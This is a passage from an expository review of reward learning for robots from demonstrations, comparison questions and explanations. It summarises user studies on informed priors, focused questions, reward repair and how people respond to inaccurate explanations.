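A robot usually bases its first comparison questions on what it learned from demonstrations. If the teacher neglected the laptop in those demonstrations, the robot may be confident in the wrong reward weight for the laptop, and it then wastes its first few questions correcting the mistake.

Merker and colleagues correct the robot's beliefs before the first question. Using the variance test and language model described earlier, the robot sorts its features into well taught, underspecified and irrelevant. It summarises what it believes about each weight as a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, and then treats each group differently. With invented numbers, the result might be:

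| Clearance from | Group | Weight after demonstrations | Weight when questions start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Well taught | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Laptop | Underspecified | 0.1 ± 0.1 | No value favoured |
| Apple | Irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0 ± 0.11 |

The spread for the apple depends on the language model's confidence, which the robot measures by querying it ten times about whether the apple matters. If nine of the ten answers are no, the robot holds the apple's weight near zero nine-tenths as firmly as it holds a typical well-taught weight.

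This starting point is called an informed prior. It leaves the robot most uncertain about the laptop, so the most informative questions usually compare two paths that pass the laptop at different distances.

In simulations of two tasks, the informed prior led to 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The biggest gap, 30.8%, came after four questions in a task where the arm carried a pointed utensil. The simulated teacher had neglected both the distance from a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Holding only the irrelevant weights near zero helped less, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding what the robot had wrongly learned.

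The researchers also ran some of the learned trajectories, without explanations, on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the knife still passed substantially closer to it after ten questions with the standard method than with the informed prior.

### One question with two reasonable answers

In the user study, the explanation identified the distance the robot was uncertain about and added, "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." The robot interprets the answers with the noisily rational model, using a separate β for each feature, as in the demonstration study. All the β values are equal when there is no explanation, but when there is one, the method sets β to zero for every feature except the identified one, as if the person had seen only that feature.

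Suppose the coffee robot offers these two paths to a teacher who cares equally about the laptop and the person:

| Path | Laptop clearance | Person clearance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| H | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

A teacher who considers both clearances prefers G and, with β at 5, would pick it about 88 times in 100. If they look only at the laptop, as the robot asked, they prefer H and would pick it about 73 times in 100 at the same β.

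Both answers are honest, but the robot can misinterpret either one. Ignoring noise, it would draw these conclusions:

| What the teacher does | If the robot assumes attention to both | If the robot assumes attention only to the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Considers both and picks G | The laptop counts less than three times as much as the person | The teacher wants the coffee closer to the laptop |
| Considers only the laptop and picks H | The laptop counts more than three times as much as the person | The teacher wants the coffee farther from the laptop |

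The conclusions in the top right and bottom left are wrong. The top right is more worrying, because a teacher who keeps balancing the two clearances after the explanation can teach the robot the opposite of what they want.

### Twelve people and eighty questions each

Merker and colleagues had twelve people each try four conditions: neither the informed prior nor the explanation, the informed prior alone, the explanation alone, and both. In each condition, they answered ten questions for a robot that had been poorly taught about the laptop and ten for one poorly taught about the person. The robot updated its beliefs after every answer. The researchers showed the trajectories in a simulator because it would be unsafe to let a real arm perform arbitrary ones.

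As in the demonstration study, the researchers gave participants all four goals, supplied the initial demonstrations (here from a simulated teacher) and always named the right feature. They also showed participants three good trajectories before each condition.

After ten questions, both the informed prior (F(1,11) = 126.68) and the explanation (F(1,11) = 71.92) had improved the reward the robot achieved (both p < 0.001). The explanation helped more when the robot had the informed prior (F(1,11) = 15.33, p = 0.002). The table compares each condition with having neither the prior nor the explanation. The effect size is the average gain divided by how much that gain varied between people.

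| Condition | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Informed prior alone | 1.36 | 0.003 |
| Explanation alone | 1.55 | 0.001 |
| Both | 5.84 | below 0.001 |

The effect size of 5.84 is very large and is strong evidence that the combination works reliably in this task. It doesn't mean that the combination improved the reward about four times as much as either part did, because effect size also rises when participants improve by similar amounts. That is likely here, since all participants had the same goals and taught a robot with the same initial beliefs.

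It is less clear how much of the explanation's benefit came from people answering differently. In this method, the explanation directs the person's attention to the laptop, but it also changes how the robot interprets the answer and which questions it asks. Once the robot assumes that people consider only the laptop, it expects to learn nothing from comparing two paths equally far from the laptop, so it stops asking about such pairs. Both the explanation alone and the informed prior alone direct the questions towards the laptop, which may be why they did about equally well (p = 0.976).

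The demonstration study had a similar problem, but the researchers checked what happened without the special weighting, and the explanation's advantage disappeared. The same check here would need a fifth condition, in which people got the explanation but the robot chose its questions and interpreted the answers in the ordinary way.

### Less work, but no clear favourite

The explanation made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose easier to understand (p = 0.026). It also lowered the average workload, which the researchers measured out of 100:

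| Prior | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.7 | 17.6 |
| Informed | 25.1 | 17.2 |

The informed prior had no significant effect on workload or any of the ratings, even though it helped the robot about as much as the explanation did. People apparently couldn't tell that the robot was asking better questions.

In the demonstration study, naming the feature didn't measurably reduce workload. It may do so for comparison questions, because much of the work in answering them is deciding what to look at, and people who have been told the feature can skip that step.

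People didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.113). However, this result is based on responses to two statements, about whether the questions covered important parts of the task and whether the robot wasted any questions. Neither statement was directly about whether people could say what they wanted.

Participants also ranked the four conditions. The two with explanations had the best average ranks (2.08 and 2.17, compared with 2.75 and 3.00 for the other two), but the differences weren't significant (p = 0.231). One participant found it "definitely easier to teach the robot" after learning what it was unclear about. Another wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and a third liked being the one to balance the features.

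Merker and colleagues also compared the workload of people who answered questions after an explanation with that of the 12 people who had given demonstrations after one in *Robots That Know What to Ask*:

| Workload out of 100 | Questions | Demonstrations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

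Clicking a button is less tiring than pushing a robot arm. The rest of the comparison is inconclusive because the two groups were small and separate, and they did different amounts of teaching (ten questions per task versus three demonstrations). The comparison also doesn't show which method teaches the robot more for the same effort. Still, the lower physical effort could be reason enough to prefer questions for someone who can't easily move a robot arm.

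### Why the benefit might not last

In the simulations, explanations were much less helpful. When the robot had the standard prior, adding an explanation caused its performance to level off lower than with the standard method alone. This happened in both tasks, whether the teacher had neglected one feature or two. With the informed prior and one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined.

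Merker and colleagues trace the decline to a limit on the weights. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect which trajectory is best, so the method fixes their scale by requiring that their squares add up to no more than 1. If one weight grows, the others may have to shrink.

Suppose the right weights for the laptop and the person are both 0.7. The robot starts with the person's weight correct and the laptop's at zero. Each time the teacher picks the path farther from the laptop, the laptop's weight goes up, and the robot's behaviour improves as the weight approaches 0.7. But these answers don't show how the laptop compares with the person, so they don't ensure that the two weights stay in balance. If the laptop's weight reaches 0.9, the person's can be no more than √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. The robot would then carry hot coffee two units closer to the person to get one unit farther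 from the laptop.

When the simulated teacher had neglected two features, the informed prior did about as well with explanations as without them. This may be because the robot asked about both features together, so the answers still showed how to balance one against the other.

With the standard prior, the demonstrations can also leave the robot with a false belief that the apple matters, and answers about the laptop never directly correct that belief.

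The user study might have missed this decline because it measured the reward after only ten questions. Merker and colleagues treat ten or fewer as a small number, and focused questions help most in this range. A household robot that spent weeks asking people to focus on the laptop could do worse than the study suggests.

Another possible reason is that the simulated people already took every feature into account in every comparison, so an explanation could only make them ignore something. Real people may overlook the laptop unless the robot mentions it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that a weak preference may mean either that two options are about equally good or that the difference between them is hard to notice.

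Real people may also still consider other things when asked to focus on one, as Merker and colleagues found with demonstrations. Their answers would then partly reflect balance, but a robot that assumes complete focus would misinterpret that information, as it does when a teacher picks G.

As a remedy, Merker and colleagues suggest asking people to consider more features once the robot has learned the neglected one, but they leave this to future work. They point out that researchers would have to find out when to widen the focus, and whether changing the instructions partway through would make the questions harder to understand or answer.

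### Whether the robot is steering the answers

Some participants wanted to balance the features themselves, which suggests a deeper objection. The teacher in the example prefers G but picks H if the robot asks them to focus on the laptop. A critic could argue that the robot's instruction produced that answer, so the robot is no longer learning what the teacher wants.

Instructions can change people's comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains machines on people's judgements, and its algorithms have to assume some rule by which people compare options. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed people's comparisons, trying to get people to follow the assumed rule. Researchers usually try to make the rule more realistic instead.

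Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for most moves, gains a point for collecting a coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared short stretches of driving. Under a "points so far" rule, the better stretch is the one that has earned more points, while under a "good decisions" rule it is the one that departs least from the best possible driving. A stretch in which the vehicle turns away from its destination to collect a coin might be better under the first rule but worse under the second.

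The researchers tried three ways of influencing people's answers. They displayed the relevant number beside each path, trained people to calculate and use it, or only reworded the question. For example, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to judge paths by the points earned so far. They also tested whether the training carried over to a different game.

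| Intervention | Target rule | Answers that fit the rule, without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the number | Good decisions | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Good decisions | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Points so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Good decisions | 72.9% | 72.6% |
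| Rewording the question | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Good decisions | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the number worked even though nobody told participants to use it. A real robot couldn't display it, because it would need to know the reward already. Training and rewording are practical, and the new wording alone made a significant difference for points so far (p = 0.016). But each of these groups had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests also seem to treat every answer as independent, although each person gave about 50, so the p-values make the effects look more certain than they are.

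In most cases, the influenced answers also led to better learned rewards. An exception was training people to use points so far, which changed their answers a great deal but led to a worse reward than no training. An algorithm therefore won't necessarily learn well just because people fit its assumption. In a version of the game with random events, a question that the researchers worded to favour a third rule significantly shifted people towards good decisions instead.

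People can follow a rule without agreeing with it, which is a problem for the coffee robot. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained to use points so far gave their rule an average of 4.2, while those trained to use good decisions gave theirs 6.3. Yet about 75% of answers in both groups fitted the target rule. A robot that looked only at the answers would not have known that one group agreed less with its rule.

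Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express what they want without changing what they want. This distinction is fair and also applies to the teacher who picks H while still wanting the robot to take G. Neither study really tests it, because the researchers gave participants their goals. In Merker and colleagues' study, the explanation brought the learned reward closer to those assigned goals. We don't know whether it would also bring the reward closer to the goals of someone with their own opinion about how much a laptop matters.

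A robot might also influence people in ways its designers don't intend. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that people's comparisons depend partly on how capable they think a machine is, and that simple prompts can change those beliefs. In their example, a car that drives perfectly should take a short route along a cliff, but a car that makes mistakes should take a longer route away from it. Similarly, if a robot says it is uncertain about the laptop, a teacher might stop trusting it to steer accurately and choose an extra-wide margin.

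These influences remain even if the robot says nothing. In a small survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated how harmful the prompts were in two pairs, each with the same meaning but different wording. The average ratings within pairs differed by 17.7 points out of 100, though the difference was significant for only one pair. People also focus on particular features without the robot suggesting any. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that comparisons alone generally can't separate what people want from what they noticed. Naming a feature gives the robot at least some information about what the person was looking at.

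So the objection is strongest when the robot treats a focused answer as the teacher's overall preference, or keeps asking focused questions after it has learned all it can from them. The coffee robot could ask about the laptop until it is sure that the teacher wants more clearance from it. It could then show G and H again without telling the teacher where to look, and use the answer to learn how much clearance from the person the teacher would give up for more clearance from the laptop.

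## Whether people can find and repair a faulty reward through its explanation

A teacher who reads "laptop 0.1, person 1" could tell the coffee robot that the laptop's number is wrong, or fix the robot in one step by changing the number to 1 themselves. This takes less work than steering a cup through another demonstration or answering dozens of questions, but it relies more on the teacher's judgement. A wrong number typed into the reward changes the robot's behaviour directly, whereas a careless answer to a comparison question moves its estimate only slightly.

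### Rejecting an explanation and choosing a better one

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, developed a method called REVEALE, which mostly asks people to recognise a good explanation, not to write one. Their example is a self-driving car that learns from drives in which the driver always stops for people walking dogs. No dog ever crosses alone. The car could therefore have learned to stop for pedestrians only, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object at all, including a plastic bag. The third reward is the right one, but all four fit the data. The method works as follows:

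1. The car learns a probability distribution over rewards from pairs of trajectories that someone has ranked, and picks the most probable reward.
2. A tester chooses a situation from the training data and asks the car to explain its reward there. The car reports the score and how much each feature influences it.
3. The tester passes or fails the explanation.
4. If it fails, the car draws another plausible reward from its distribution and explains that one too. The tester picks the explanation closer to the right reasoning. (A tester who knows exactly how much each feature should count can enter the numbers instead.)
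5. The car rules out rewards that conflict with the tester's answers, and repeats the process until it passes every test.

In a later paper, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), Mahmud and colleagues give an example of an explanation a tester might read. When a person crosses with dogs, the car attributes 0.25 to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs, 0.5 to the combination of the two and 0.1 to other objects. Someone watching would see the car stop and notice nothing wrong. But the low value for the dogs suggests that a dog on its own would count for little, so a tester could find the fault before the car encounters that situation.

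The researchers tried the method in five small simulated domains. In each, the training data left out something the robot would need to know later. The table gives the average reward the robot earned in new situations, without feedback on explanations and with feedback on two kinds of explanation, gradients and saliency maps. A gradient explanation shows how much the reward would change if each feature increased slightly. The saliency maps in this study show the same numbers without their plus or minus signs.

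| Domain | Gap in the training data | No feedback | Gradient | Saliency map | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | Water is always in the same places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | Dogs always cross with people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | Lava never appears | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav (route planning) | Roads with good phone reception also have more accidents | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
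| CoinRush | Coins and enemies always have the same colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

With gradient explanations, the robot came close to the best possible reward in every domain except route planning. More of the same training data would not have achieved this, because without feedback on explanations, accuracy stopped improving after 128 ranked pairs for the simpler rewards and 1,024 for the neural networks. The extra pairs had the same gaps as the earlier ones.

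Feedback on a plausible explanation can make a reward worse. In DogWalk, the car earned far less after feedback on the saliency maps than it did with no feedback. A map can show that dogs matter, but a car that stops for dogs and one that is rewarded for driving at them would produce the same map, so the tester would approve both.

No people took part in these experiments. Mahmud and colleagues assumed that the tester's feedback was always accurate, and averaged the results over 60 simulated runs. Their later paper describes explanations as a simple way for non-experts to check a robot, but includes no data from non-experts.

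Real testers would make mistakes, and in the method for linear rewards, one wrong ranking permanently eliminates the intended reward, because the method gives zero probability to any reward that conflicts with an answer. In theory, seven rankings of random explanations should rule out 99% of the possible rewards, but in the experiments it took 64 to reach full accuracy. Someone who ranked explanations correctly 99% of the time would have about a 47% chance of making at least one mistake in 64 rankings. At 90%, a mistake would be almost certain. The version for neural networks penalises conflicts instead of forbidding them, but it needed 256 rankings. A version for real people could also penalise conflicts when learning linear rewards, much as the noisily rational model does for comparison questions.

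Testers also need to know what a good explanation looks like. When the reward is a weighted sum, its gradient is the list of weights, so to pass or fail that explanation, testers must decide whether the weights are right.

### Showing a failure beside a success

People may find it easier to judge two scenes than two lists of numbers. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023), a person sees a robot fail and then sees it succeed in a slightly different scene. For example, a household robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner demonstrates what it should have done. A program then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would make the robot act almost as the owner did, such as replacing the glass mug with a ceramic one. The owner watches the robot succeed in the changed scene, which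 Peng and colleagues call a counterfactual demonstration, and says whether the mug's material should matter.

If the owner says the material doesn't matter, the program copies their demonstration many times with mugs of different materials and trains the robot on all the copies. If the owner thinks of the glass object as a cup and not a mug, the material matters and the program makes no copies. The robot can't work this out for itself, because the answer depends on what the owner wants.

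Peng and colleagues first checked whether people needed the counterfactual. They asked five people to say which properties of the objects mattered for tasks with a simulated robot arm, and none of them beat chance. Two selected too many properties because they weren't sure what would affect the robot, and the other three selected too few. When told to have the robot put an object on the blue pan, for example, people selected the target's colour but not its shape, because they didn't consider that the target could have been something other than a pan.

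In the main experiment, 20 people each worked through 12 failures in three simulated domains. They watched the robot fail, said what they thought had caused it, then saw the counterfactual and answered again. In all three domains, they identified the cause significantly more accurately after seeing the counterfactual (p < 0.001). The gain was largest with the robot arm, where objects could have any of 29 shapes and 81 colours.

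This isn't surprising, since the counterfactual differed from the failure only in the thing people had to name, and they were answering for the second time. The result on whether people approved changes they shouldn't have is more useful. Some participants had a goal such as reaching the blue object, and then saw the robot succeed with a red one. In 79% of cases, they correctly said that this didn't fit their goal. In the other cases, a real robot might have learned to ignore a colour its owner cared about.

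The method needs fewer demonstrations because one answer can apply to many scenes. If the colour of one object doesn't matter, a single demonstration with the robot arm can become 81, and if its shape doesn't matter either, it can become 2,349. When Peng and colleagues trained robots on these copies, more accurate answers led to more efficient learning. However, they used simulated answers that were right as often as the participants had been, rather than each person's own answers. They also generated the counterfactuals from ideal demonstrations, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the owner's demonstration is clumsy.

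The robots in this study learned actions, not a reward, but telling one to ignore a mug's material is like setting a feature's weight to zero. The coffee robot has the opposite problem, because it ignores the laptop, which matters. Suppose its teacher demonstrates path B and the program looks for a change to the scene that would make the robot take B too. Removing the laptop wouldn't work, because the robot takes A because of the person. Removing the person would work, since B then scores 0.08 and A scores 0.02. The program would then ask the teacher whether the person should matter, and the teacher would say yes without the laptop being mentioned.

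### Experts who wrote the wrong reward

The teacher could avoid this detour by editing the laptop's weight directly. To do this well, they would have to predict how the robot will behave with the new weight, which even experts find hard. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a very small game. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

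The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Participants could write a correct reward simply by giving the agent 1 point whenever it wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise. The table compares this reward with one participant's submission.

| Agent's state | A reward that works | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
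| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

An agent with the participant's reward should stay at the water and drink for the rest of the game. It earns 0.3 on most steps there, but if it goes for food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose a point per step until it gets back. Each of the participant's numbers still looks reasonable on its own, since being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and the other two states fall in between.

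Of the 30 experts, 16 (53%) submitted rewards that failed to encode the task. Most of these mistakes appeared only in some layouts. 83% of the rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when the two were in opposite corners. An expert who tested a faulty reward in an easy layout could therefore have concluded that it was correct.

Booth and colleagues took notes as participants thought aloud, and found that 83% had judged how good each state was on its own. A reinforcement learning algorithm instead adds up rewards over time, so a mediocre state that the agent can stay in may be worth more than a good one that is hard to reach. Only 30% of participants mentioned this. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to wait at the water, yet submitted a reward function that gave that state 0.5 and failed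 when the food was far away.

Trial and error also misled people. Booth and colleagues took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, and retrained agents on all of these participants' rewards using three standard algorithms. For 15 participants (68%), at least one algorithm did much better with a reward they had abandoned than with the one they submitted. Participants had been choosing rewards that suited their own algorithm and settings.

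These experts didn't need the reward explained, because they had written every number and knew what each one referred to. They would have got full marks on a test of features and weights, yet more than half didn't foresee what the agent would do. A household user who reads a clear list of weights faces the same problem with less training. The comparison isn't exact, because changing one weight in a reward that mostly works is easier than writing all of them, and the coffee robot's reward adds up clearances along a path and doesn't let the robot collect points by staying in one place. But a teacher who raises the laptop's weight too far would make the robot crowd the person, and they couldn't tell this from the number alone.

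Booth's doctoral thesis, *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment* (2024), describes this game as a trivial setting. It also reports that people debug systems better when they can inspect examples chosen to bring out a particular behaviour. Booth ends by speculating about how tools for inspecting such examples could help people revise a specification, but leaves this for later work.

### Giving people a score for the reward

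*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* has since tested one such tool in the same game. Eleven practitioners saw pairs of rewards, mostly written by Booth's participants, and chose the better one in each pair for training an agent. They also received a ranking of 12 trajectories that the reward should match. The researchers presented this ranking as an expert's, but had generated it from how long the agent went without hunger in each trajectory. In some rounds, the practitioners also saw a score for how well each reward's own ranking of the trajectories agreed with it, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If a reward orders five of six pairs of trajectories correctly and one wrongly, it scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

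Practitioners chose the better reward 65% of the time from the rewards alone and 93% of the time with the score. Adding a chart of the two rankings raised accuracy only to 95%, although most participants liked that version best. Three of the 11 practitioners made no mistakes without the score. Six others took longer without the score than with it and still chose less well, so the extra time didn't make up for not having it. One participant wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function" and guess what will happen.

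Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than repairing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a pad. All could watch 15 pairs of landings, knew which landing an expert preferred in each pair, and could check how their current weights scored both. Six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences overall, which updated after every change.

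| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Landings on the pad | 20% | 63% |
| Average number of adjustments | 50 | 44 |

The score made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.042) and lowered workload by about 30%. But the groups were very small, and results varied widely within them. The figures for the five people without the score match those of a group in which one person succeeded completely and four failed completely.

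The people without the score could already see which pairs their weights got wrong, so the score only summarised information they had. It may have helped because changing one weight can fix some pairs and break others, and it is hard to keep track of 15 pairs at once. Even with the score, these specialists needed dozens of adjustments, far more than a robot's owner would put up with. Muslimani and colleagues drew a similar conclusion and went on to train rewards automatically to maximise the score, so that the person only compares trajectories and never adjusts the weights.

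### Judging whether an update helped

Someone has to decide whether to keep a repair. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat studied how well people do this. Participants watched an agent cross a grid and corrected any moves they disagreed with. The agent gained points for blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and every step. A program then replaced it with the agent that best matched the corrections, chosen from a small ready-made set. Each agent in the set had learned from different reward weights, so the replacement could be worse than the original, and the researchers told participants this.

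Participants did this five times. The researchers recruited 308 people, kept data from 280, and gave each person one of four displays:

- **No demonstration.** A message announced the update, and the new agent took over automatically.
- **Same board.** The old and new agents played side by side on the board where the person had given the corrections.
- **Random board.** They played side by side on a board picked at random.
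- **Contrasting board.** They played side by side on the board where their scores differed most.

People who saw one of the last three displays chose which agent to keep. The researchers counted a choice as correct overall if the chosen agent did better on average across 18 boards. When an update was harmful by this measure, people who saw the contrasting board rejected it 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw a replay of the familiar board (p = 0.0002).

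The replay was better for the narrower question of whether an update had improved play on the board where people gave their corrections. When it had, 89.8% of those who saw that board again recognised the improvement, against 77.7% of those who saw the contrasting board. Those who saw the replay also gave higher ratings for how well the display showed the effect of their feedback. Overall satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the displays.

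A replay can mislead for the same reason as testing the coffee robot in only one room. A laptop weight of 0.3 changes nothing in the first room but fixes the problem in the second. A correction could also fix the problem in the room where the teacher noticed it and cause a new one elsewhere.

The size of the benefit is uncertain for two reasons. The statistical tests appear to count every choice separately, although each person made several, so the differences look more certain than they are. A bigger problem is that the researchers picked the contrasting board using the true scores for balls and lava, which a robot still learning what its owner wants doesn't have. The robot could instead look for situations where the old and new rewards lead to very different behaviour, but the study didn't test displays chosen that way.

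### Which repairs people can manage

People may soon have little reason to write rewards themselves. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models now write and revise rewards that typically far surpass human-written ones. People still have to judge whether the resulting behaviour is what they wanted, which can be hard. Two of the researchers watched videos of trained robots and rated whether they had completed the task. Their ratings correlated well with benchmark scores for simple manipulation tasks such as pressing a button (0.78), but poorly for robots assisting patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26). In one video, a robot scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Viewers can't see force, so a robot explaining this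 behaviour would need to give the force as a number.

People can usually tell which of two behaviours they want when the difference is visible, and they can often say that a feature shouldn't matter once they have seen the robot succeed without it. In both cases, a program had already found what to show them, either the board where two agents differed most or the one change that made the robot succeed. People did much worse when they had to work out for themselves which properties mattered, what effects four numbers would have or how to set eight weights well.

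The coffee robot's teacher could therefore change the laptop's weight from 0.1 to 1 and let the robot find rooms where the two weights lead to different paths. The robot could show both paths side by side before accepting the change, and people handle that kind of choice well. If the teacher had typed 10 by mistake, another room would show the robot brushing past someone to stay clear of the laptop. The teacher would still have to notice that 0.1 is wrong. The experiments on REVEALE assumed that testers would always notice a faulty reward, but the experts who wrote rewards for the hunger game often didn't.

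## What happens when the explanation is wrong or the reward has no nameable parts

In Merker and colleagues' two user studies, every explanation named the right feature, and the reward had only four features, all easy to name. A robot in a home would have to rely on its own diagnosis, which could be wrong. Its reward might also be a neural network, which has no list of features to name.

### When the robot names the wrong feature

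The variance test can miss a feature that the teacher neglected, or flag one that the teacher handled well. The informed prior discards whatever the robot has learned about a flagged feature, so a wrongly flagged one starts with an average weight of zero even though the teacher cares about it. In Merker and colleagues' simulations of comparison questions, a robot with this error began with a worse reward than one given the true diagnosis, and stayed behind until the answers had replaced the lost information. This happened with height above the table in the coffee task, for example.

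Suppose the coffee robot has its usual weights of 0.1 for the laptop and 1 for the person, and wrongly infers that its teacher neglected the person. The table shows which paths it would take in two choices described earlier. Path A passes close to the laptop, and path H close to the person.

| Stage | Laptop weight | Person weight | A or B (teacher wants B) | G or H (teacher wants G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
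| Before the diagnosis | 0.1 | 1 | A | G |
| After the wrong diagnosis | 0.1 | 0 | B | H |
| After enough answers about the person | 0.1 | 1 | A | G |

Because of the wrong diagnosis, the robot carries hot coffee past someone it used to avoid. It also chooses B, as the teacher wants, but only because it now ignores the person. A teacher who saw only that choice would think the robot had improved. Once the answers restore the person's weight, the robot returns to its original state, and the laptop's weight is still wrong.

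In this method, a wrong explanation does more damage than a wrong diagnosis alone. Once the robot has asked people to focus on the person, it learns nothing about the laptop from their answers. Without the explanation, some answers would still move the weight the robot gives the laptop in the right direction, though slowly, because the prior treats that weight as already known. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the diagnosis carry over into the prior. They suggest that the robot could revise its diagnosis as answers arrive, but leave this to future work.

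For demonstrations, the best evidence comes from simulated robots that asked about features at random. In a small navigation task with two features, Merker and colleagues found that these robots levelled off at a lower score than the robot using the variance test, which did as well as one given the answer. For a task with irrelevant objects on a table, such as an apple, they assumed that a person asked to demonstrate only how to handle those objects would repeat their earlier behaviour, so a wrong request would do little more than waste a demonstration.

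Real teachers might react differently. They could stay well away from the apple and pass closer to the laptop, or conclude that the robot has no trouble with the laptop because it asked about something else. The second reaction is plausible, since people in Habibian and colleagues' survey thought the robot understood the features it didn't ask about better than the ones it did.

### How people respond to inaccurate explanations

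Nobody seems to have tested how people respond to a wrong explanation of a learned reward. The closest experiments on rewards are surveys by Sanneman and colleagues, in which people ranked features less accurately after seeing misleading heat maps. But the researchers wrote those rewards themselves, and participants had no robot to correct.

There is more direct evidence from driving. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car in situations such as slowing for a pedestrian on a foggy day. Each person saw nine situations, three times each. The car drove in exactly the same way each time, and only its explanation changed:

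- **Accurate.** The car correctly described what it was doing and why.
- **Wrong reason.** It correctly described what it was doing but gave a false reason.
- **Wrong action and reason.** It got both wrong.

After each video, people rated how comfortable they would be relying on the car, whether they would rather take control, how satisfied they were with the explanation and how confident they were in the car's driving. Errors in the explanation worsened all four ratings, and larger errors worsened them more. *What Did My Car Say?* also reports a stronger effect when the situation seemed more dangerous. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), which covers the same experiment, reports that the pattern was very consistent across situations. It also reports that people were reluctant to rely on the car even when its explanations were accurate.

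People lost confidence in the car's driving even though the driving hadn't changed. Their reaction may be reasonable. If a car brakes for a pedestrian but says it is braking for roadworks, a passenger has reason to wonder whether it detected the pedestrian at all, and whether it would brake next time.

These errors were unusually easy to notice. Participants saw both the accurate and faulty versions of every situation, and anyone can see whether there is a pedestrian in the road. Kaufman and colleagues contrast driving with fields that need expertise, and describe an earlier study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. The coffee robot's teacher is probably in the same position as those non-experts. If the robot says it is unsure about the person when the real problem is the laptop, the teacher can't spot the error by looking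 at the table.

Ratings also don't show whether people made worse predictions or decisions. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) measured decisions in missions where people worked with a robot that inspected buildings and announced whether each was safe. Some versions of the robot were always right, while others had a faulty camera and could not detect threats that could only be seen. The robot gave no explanation, stated its confidence, or reported what its sensors had found. Both the robot's ability and the type of explanation affected how much people trusted it, how often they followed its advice and how many of their decisions were correct.

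But the faulty camera could make the robot's advice wrong as well as its explanation, so comparing good and faulty robots can't show how much harm a wrong explanation does by itself. Kaufman and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the driving constant. A study of learned rewards could do the same by giving every teacher a robot with the same faulty reward and giving some of them an explanation that names the wrong feature. It could then measure how well the robot learned from each teacher's next demonstrations.

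### Explaining a neural reward with pairs of trajectories

A neural network can score a situation without having any part that stands for a laptop or a person. Some researchers make such a reward readable by training a decision tree to imitate the network, but the tree is only as accurate a description as it is an imitation. Others learn the reward as a tree from the start, which can make the reward less accurate.

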